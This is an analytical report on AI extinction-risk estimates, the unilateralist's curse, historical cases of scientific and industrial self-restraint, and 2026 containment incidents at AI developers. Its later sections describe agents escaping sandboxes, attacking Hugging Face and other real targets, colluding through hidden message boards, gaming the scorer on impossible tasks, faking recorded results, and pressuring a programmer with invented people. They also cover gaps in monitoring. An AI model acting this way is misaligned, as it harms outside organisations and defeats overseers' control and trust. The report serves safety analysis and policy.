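That result assumes that the errors are independent and not skewed by self-interest, but real developers hire from one another, read the same research and profit from going ahead. The table shows what happens if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and if they are independent but self-interest makes everyone's estimate 5 points too low on average.

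| Chance of wrongly going ahead | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Self-interested errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| At least one of five | 58% | 41% | 84% |
| Five acting on their average | 1% | 10% | 13% |

Correlation between developers' errors weakens the curse, because they are more often right or wrong together, but it also makes pooling their estimates much less useful. However many developers joined the pool, it would still go wrong about 8 percent of the time. If self-interest lowered every estimate by 10 points, the average would be as likely as not to fall below the tolerance, even with a hundred developers. A pool therefore needs people who don't gain from the decision. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, similarly advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which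 they have a political or financial stake.

Developers could also correct for the curse individually. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse mostly affects people who ignore the possibility that they are wrong. A developer that notices four competent rivals holding back has some evidence that its own estimate is too low. In the example with independent errors, if each of the five developers went ahead only when its own estimate was below about 2 percent, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 58 to about 17 percent. But a company that would accept a true risk of 10 percent would have to be unusually modest to hold back when its own estimate was 5 percent.

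Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite problem. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent, which all five would accept. There would still be an 84 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly estimates it at more than 10 percent and blocks a step that everyone should want. Acting on the average estimate would lower that chance to 13 percent. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without wider consent. When the possible harm is extinction, though, wrongly blocking a step is much less harmful than wrongly taking it, because developers can usually take a blocked step later.

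### How far apart the estimates are

Real estimates vary, if anything, more widely than those in the example. Several of the prominent estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's come from a note in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Neel Nanda's from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and the survey result from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

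| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | About 40% | An outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction |
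| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |

These figures are rough guesses. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas described his as "very approximate vibes" and said it changes from day to day. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such numbers as "gut feeling". If one person's estimate is that unstable, errors of 10 points between companies are plausible.

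But the curse doesn't fully explain why companies go ahead. Amodei runs one of the leading developers, and his 25 percent is far above the tolerance in the example. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI development as a roll of the dice, because developers can change the odds of disaster. He also thinks Anthropic's existence reduces the overall risk, partly because rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff. If the company ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, he writes, "we would stop".

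So his decision depends on how much influence he thinks his own company has, which is probably even harder to judge than the overall danger and at least as easily biased by self-interest. The curse can then return, because if several developers each ask whether their participation helps, the ones that most overrate their good influence will be the ones that carry on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses the name "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" for Amodei's belief that running everything very well, with a moderate amount of caution, can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it, and he considers even the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully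 inadequate". The main question is whether methods that control today's models will still work on systems much more capable than people. Good operations are essential if those methods will work, but otherwise a company could follow its procedures perfectly and still lose control.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, is closer to Mowshowitz. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term.

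With views as different as Christiano's and Hubinger's inside the companies, what a developer does depends heavily on whose estimate it follows. Resignations could also shift the balance. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, even if nobody has learned anything new.

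Surveys of the wider field show less alarm. The 2023 survey in the table had a median of 5 percent but a mean of 16.2, because a minority gave very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10. That is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it can't show whether sceptics like Dietterich were less likely to respond.

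O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked what worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risks, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use. This doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5 percent, since someone can think extinction has a 1-in-20 chance and still worry more about something more likely. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence of what frontier developers' staff believe.

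Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts the predictions of doom, argues that programs which improve their own code do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. He disputes the forecast, but there is much less disagreement about present systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that these systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also considers current risks low. Hubinger fears what recursive self-improvement might produce, so a good safety record today would not settle the argument.

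### Do warnings bring people together?

Argument alone seems to change few minds. In one long forecasting tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) were further apart on AI than on any other risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few of them changed their views during the tournament.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, doubted that events would do much better. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which smoke filled a room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the fire. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire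 alarm for?*, he writes that smoke seeping under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but that the alarm lets people leave without embarrassment. He expected no equivalent for AGI. He also points out that important inventions have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they appeared.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* worked a little like the alarm he thought would never come. It offered no new evidence about AI, but 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed it, including the chief scientist of OpenAI. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that everybody else knows it. An engineer who had worried privately could now see more than a thousand colleagues admitting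 to the same worry.

People could sign the letter without agreeing on how large the danger is. Thomas signed it, and so did Dean Ball, who is far more hopeful. But the signers asked only for the tools to slow development, and their disagreements about the danger would return when people had to decide whether to use those tools.

There is better evidence that a visible failure can persuade someone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a leading supporter of faster AI development, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%*, Coxon thought such incidents gave laboratories a warning that could help them coordinate, but he feared a global race might still be hard to avoid. *International Agreements to Limit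 Frontier AI* predicts that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Opinion among researchers has probably moved too. In 2023, about 35 percent wanted slower development and about as many wanted it faster (The Decoder, *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*). By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys had different respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain, and neither can show whether incidents caused it.

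A warning can help even if it doesn't bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident is three times as likely if AI is heading for disaster as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of disaster at 5 percent should now put it at about 14 percent, and someone who had put it at 40 percent should now put it at 67. The gap between them has grown from 35 points to 53, but the more optimistic one has now passed the 10 percent tolerance, so both have reason to hold back. Someone who started at 1 percent would reach only 3 percent and carry on, and that person may matter most because of the unilateralist's curse.

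People can also draw different lessons from the same incident. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Samuel Hammond links the recent losses of control to monitoring and isolation that were inadequate for such capable models. He takes this as a reason to pace development. But a developer could accept his diagnosis and improve its monitoring without changing its view of how hard alignment is. Someone who already thought alignment was unsolved would see the same break-in as evidence that models pursue aims nobody gave them, a problem that better monitoring might reveal but wouldn't fix.

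A developer may then fix the visible symptom and regain its confidence too early. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during training, and the company discovered this only after the break-in. The break-in was visible from outside and led investigators to this hidden failure. If OpenAI had prevented the break-in with a stronger barrier, it might not have found the message board.

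A period without incidents is better evidence that a repair worked if a remaining fault would probably have caused a visible incident. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its repair removed the underlying fault, and six months pass without an incident. If a remaining fault would have caused a visible incident 90 percent of the time, the developer can be 91 percent confident in the repair. If the repair mainly hides such faults, so that a remaining one would have caused a visible incident only 10 percent of the time, its confidence should rise to just 53 percent. To learn more, the developer would have to look for the fault directly, for instance by testing the model without the new barrier in a setting where an escape can do no harm.

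## What happened in other fields when people agreed that a danger was real?

Scientists and companies in other fields have several times recognised a danger in their own work and tried to restrain themselves. The companies were more like frontier AI developers because they had revenue at stake, while the scientists mostly risked losing time and credit for discoveries. But only the scientists stopped an activity altogether, as a pause in AI would require.

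### Physicists and the chain reaction

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to stop physicists from publishing results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Researchers had just discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the reaction could spread through the uranium and cause an enormous explosion. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters, telegrams and interviews to piece together what followed.

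Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Fermi still agreed to delay his papers if most of his colleagues wanted to. By early April, a group in Washington, two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr had promised to cooperate, although Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

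The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. He and his two colleagues were as alarmed by Hitler as the Americans were, but they expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep such an unusual agreement, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, they might lose credit and research funding. A mistaken American news release also made them think the secret was already out. They replied within about a week of the invitation that they would publish.

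Columbia's physicists then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments. The three French physicists had been enough to end the plan. They behaved much like a player in an assurance game who doubts that the others will hold back. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

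A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Scientists in the countries at war were already withholding their results, but Americans were still publishing. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and they never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative they chose.

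That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without realising that it mattered for a bomb. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He expected authors to get credit later, when the journals or a book could print their papers with the original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

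The fall of France had made the danger much harder to doubt, and the editors could block a paper even if its author disagreed. But the physicists continued their work while hiding it from an enemy, and some went on to build the bomb. Their success is a better precedent for AI developers keeping dangerous methods secret than for slowing development.

### Biologists who stopped their experiments

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. One kind of experiment would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Another would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so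 an accident might spread the new genes among people.

Any well-equipped laboratory could have broken ranks, and nobody had the power to punish it. Berg later wrote that laboratories universally observed the moratorium. It cost them little, because it covered only part of their field and they had already planned a meeting to reconsider it. That meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar in California, where about 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most of the work could restart under graded containment:

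- **Minimal risk:** ordinary precautions, such as laboratory coats and no eating or drinking.
- **Low risk:** restricted access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that might release droplets.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, and air pressure kept below that outside so that air flows inwards.
- **High risk:** airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of all air and waste before it leaves.

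The scientists also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into rules for the researchers it funded, but private companies didn't have to follow them. Over the next few years officials relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than many had feared.

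AI developers have borrowed the idea of containment that gets stricter as the danger grows. But the biologists could choose a containment level before an experiment, based on its ingredients, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Unlike a bacterium, an AI system might also persuade someone to release it.

Researchers agreed less about the danger in the influenza pause of 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They still thought the work was important, and wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss the risks. About a year later, they declared the pause over in countries where governments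 had settled the conditions for the work, although some other scientists still thought the experiments too dangerous.

In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with case-by-case review. The government had more power than fellow scientists had over laboratories that needed its money, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to join the pause.

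### A warning ten years early

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. Living things use amino acids of one "handedness" and sugars of the other. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms, so it might evade immune systems and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had spent years working towards a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* that nobody should create one.

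Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at building mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had also signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it was safe. Two American funders have refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium, according to ECOticias. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported that there were no known projects to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had all previously funded some.

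Researchers give up very little by not building mirror bacteria. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains. Estimates of how long it will be before anyone could build a mirror bacterium range from 10 to 30 years, so nobody is giving up a product that is nearly ready. In AI, by contrast, the abilities that make a system valuable, such as writing software or doing research, are often the ones that make it dangerous.

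Biologists still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in cells. Some scientists want to use it to manufacture drugs, while others think it would bring researchers too close to creating mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well short of a living bacterium, because otherwise even a small breach would put the world at risk. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger, arguing that some mirror molecules do provoke immune responses and that several common antibiotics should still work.

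The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria don't expect voluntary restraint to last on its own. Mirror bacteria could be made dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could remove that safeguard. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments. It is too soon to call the case a success, because nobody has yet had both the ability and a strong reason to break the agreement.

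### Reactor owners who inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They agreed to let one another's experts examine how they ran their plants, but they did not agree to stop or slow down.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear plant every two years, spending two weeks on site and several more weeks preparing and reviewing the results. About a third of the team were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those borrowed for a single inspection could not come from the company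 being inspected. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were checking.

INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. The owners' joint insurance company also saw the grades and charged the best plants less. A company that left INPO would have to arrange equally good oversight or risk losing its insurance.

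Embarrassment alone did not always work. From December 1984, inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, but the owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors. The plant changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered a shutdown and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could also suspend a member, but according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to.

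The same report describes large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven, and plants' output had risen from 63 percent of what they could have generated to a median above 91 percent. But INPO was reporting on its own success, and government regulation and experience must have helped too. Since every operator had joined, nobody could compare members with non-members.

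Safety therefore competed with profit less than one might expect. A plant that runs at 91 percent of capacity instead of 63 produces about 44 percent more electricity. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors. Owners gained a lot from reliable plants, whereas an AI developer that delays a model mostly loses revenue. INPO's methods are therefore more likely to get AI developers to improve their security or monitoring than to get them to wait.

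### Chemical companies that checked themselves

American chemical companies started their Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. By 1990 only 14 percent of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. Under the programme, the industry's main trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

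Members assessed their own progress and set their own targets. The rules required them to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not set an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 test of the programme, quotes a board member who described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By then, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

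King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry that year. This let them test whether members were improving faster than similar non-members.

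Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Dirtier firms had also been more likely to join, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from criticism.

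The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. The evidence that the programme did not help is stronger, at least for emissions. The National Commission quotes a more favourable analysis, according to which executives pressed their less compliant peers to follow the codes, but King and Lenox found no sign that such pressure made members cleaner.

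They suggest that the companies were protecting their shared reputation more than the air and water. A trade association can improve its members' reputation without changing what they do. AI developers who want to look responsible after an accident could be tempted to do the same. In finance, American regulators began a voluntary programme in 2004 that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The regulators ended it during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

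### What made the difference

The size of a disaster does not explain how strongly an industry responds. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet within nine months the US nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to oversee safety. Bhopal killed thousands, and the US chemical industry responded with a much weaker programme. The table compares four conditions that might matter more.

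| Case | Commercial stakes | Parties that had to cooperate | Could others spot a breach? | Would one party's failure hurt the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Some | A handful of laboratories | Yes, in print | Yes, if it helped Germany | Collapsed |
| Fission, 1940 | Low | American physicists and editors | Yes, before printing | Yes, if it helped Germany | Held until wartime secrecy took over |
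| Recombinant DNA | Low at first | Many laboratories | Usually, on publication | Yes, through stricter rules | Held for seven months, then became rules |
| H5N1 | Low | A few dozen researchers | Usually, on publication | Yes, through stricter rules | Held for about a year |
| Mirror life | Low so far | Many laboratories | Sometimes | Yes, physically | Holding, but untested |
| INPO | High | 26 companies in 2011 | Yes, on site | Yes, financially | Lasting |
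| Responsible Care | High | About 180 companies | Rarely | Yes, in reputation | No visible effect on members' emissions |

Low commercial stakes come closest to explaining why scientists managed to stop. None of these cases involved competing companies giving up a profitable product for long because they agreed it was dangerous. Stopping would be harder for frontier developers with billions of dollars in revenue than it was for the biologists of 1974, and unlike INPO's members, they might not earn back the cost of caution through better performance.

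The small number of frontier developers helps, but less than it seems to. The 1939 plan needed only a handful of laboratories to cooperate, and it failed because one did not. Government regulation also limited competition among INPO's members, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The US Navy's submarine fleet is the extreme case, because it had a single owner. The Navy lost a submarine in an accident about once every three years between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. It then gave separate officials authority over safety, so that managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only designs those officials had approved. By 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under the new system. An AI company could divide authority in the same way, but its safety officials, unlike the Navy's, would still hear that a rival was about to overtake the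 company.

Inspection is harder in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor stays in one place and uses a known design. The National Commission expected INPO to be hard to copy in offshore oil, where companies move around, keep changing their technology and guard it from competitors. Frontier AI companies also keep changing and guarding their technology, and they can train models in private. Physicists' restraint was easier to check, because anyone could open a journal and see whether they had published. Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could have access similar to that of INPO's inspectors, but they would lack equally good measures. INPO could track emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and nobody has a comparable measure of misalignment.

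Shared liability gave reactor owners a reason to care about one another's plants. The Price-Anderson Act limits what a plant's owner must pay after an accident and makes the other owners contribute if the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that owners created INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other. King and Lenox emphasise the regulator's power to punish a bad operator. The two explanations are compatible, since Peach Bottom's owner gave in only after the regulator intervened.

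AI developers could make a similar arrangement, but sharing the cost of accidents can make companies careless. If five developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally, an accident that caused $10 billion of damage would cost each of them $2 billion. Each would gain a reason to prevent accidents at the other four, but would have less reason to prevent its own, because doing so would save it $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The nuclear industry reduces this problem with inspections and cheaper insurance for well-run plants. Developers would need both too, and the arrangement would work best for accidents small enough that someone could pay for them.

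## Has isolating and testing a system worked when developers tried it?

Biologists restarted their experiments in 1975 because they trusted graded containment. AI developers have a similar procedure, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both used it on models they considered dangerous.

A careful developer first restricts who and what can reach a new model. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities and misalignment, adds safeguards, and tests it again before letting more people use it. Each step has drawbacks and can miss problems.

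| Step | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Slower research, while engineers rebuild their tools behind barriers | Unknown gaps in the barrier, and harm inside the company |
| Test | Staff time, computing power and delay | Abilities the test fails to draw out, and models that behave well because they recognise a test |
| Add safeguards | Computing power, and mistaken blocks on legitimate work | New ways around the safeguards |
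| Test again | More delay | Problems unlike the ones found before |
| Widen use | Lost sales while access is narrow | Leaks through partners, and rare failures that need many users to appear |

The steps can also work against each other. To find out the worst a model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that would protect the public, so testing may be riskier than ordinary use. Delaying a model's release doesn't remove the danger either, because the developer runs many copies during training and its engineers use the model before customers do.

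### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, chiefly one it never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through previously unknown security flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

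Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part.

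The agents caused serious harm by trying to cheat on a test. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the attack were among them. The agents also misunderstood the scoring, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for clues that could not improve their scores.

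The outside investigation had important limits. It covered only dates that OpenAI chose and seven agreed questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their actions, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scorer.

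### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had started leaving notes for each other during training in May. One OpenAI team saw some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, later that month. This was before the break-in, but the people who later had to respond did not understand the importance of what the team had seen.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were communicating this way. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. OpenAI connected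 the activity to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role a day later.

OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have caught the attack, but did not use it in the July tests. In many training runs, other AI systems monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had learned from the incident what to look for.

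OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. It had left those protections out of the tests. Leaders' concern does little good if their company tests models without its best safeguards and the person who responds to an alarm lets the work continue.

### Similar failures elsewhere

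OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, the test environment had internet access, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The earliest break-ins dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed them.

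The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic found this pattern somewhat encouraging but warned that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

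Meta reported in early August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also compromised a real target during a hacking test. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the contractor Irregular had accidentally given that model internet access too. Rival developers that hire the same contractor can therefore have the same flaw in their isolation. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour, and its process for approving tests with weaker safeguards.

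The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. It deliberately gave models internet access so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, but the programmer refused.

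AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. The harmful activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its own incident. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Even rare failures become likely when developers run enough tests. Anthropic found about one break-in for every 23,500 runs it reviewed. At that rate, a developer that launched 50,000 agents should expect about two break-ins, though the rate will vary greatly between tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments.

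In most of these cases, the system was never well isolated. A contractor left access open in Anthropic's and Meta's tests, and AISI allowed it on purpose. OpenAI's case is more worrying because the company had tested its sandbox and agents still found flaws that nobody there knew about. As models get better at hacking, the fact that a barrier held last year becomes weaker evidence that it will contain the next model.

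More than one layer of protection would help. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 1,000 runs and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 50 agents would escape in 50,000 runs and five of them would go undetected. The failures might not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding.

Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it now expects outside testers to check the isolation before every test, ask the model to look for a way out under close supervision, and make sure the task is possible. Testers should also set explicit limits for the agents and monitor them live.

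These measures contain bad behaviour without removing its cause. To study one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating or left room for it. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as badly in the same simulations. So better training tasks could reduce the number of agents that try to escape, but Anthropic does not think cheating explains every kind of misalignment.

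### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Astra, another OpenAI model, took no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

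OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, as a cautious developer should. It stopped only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

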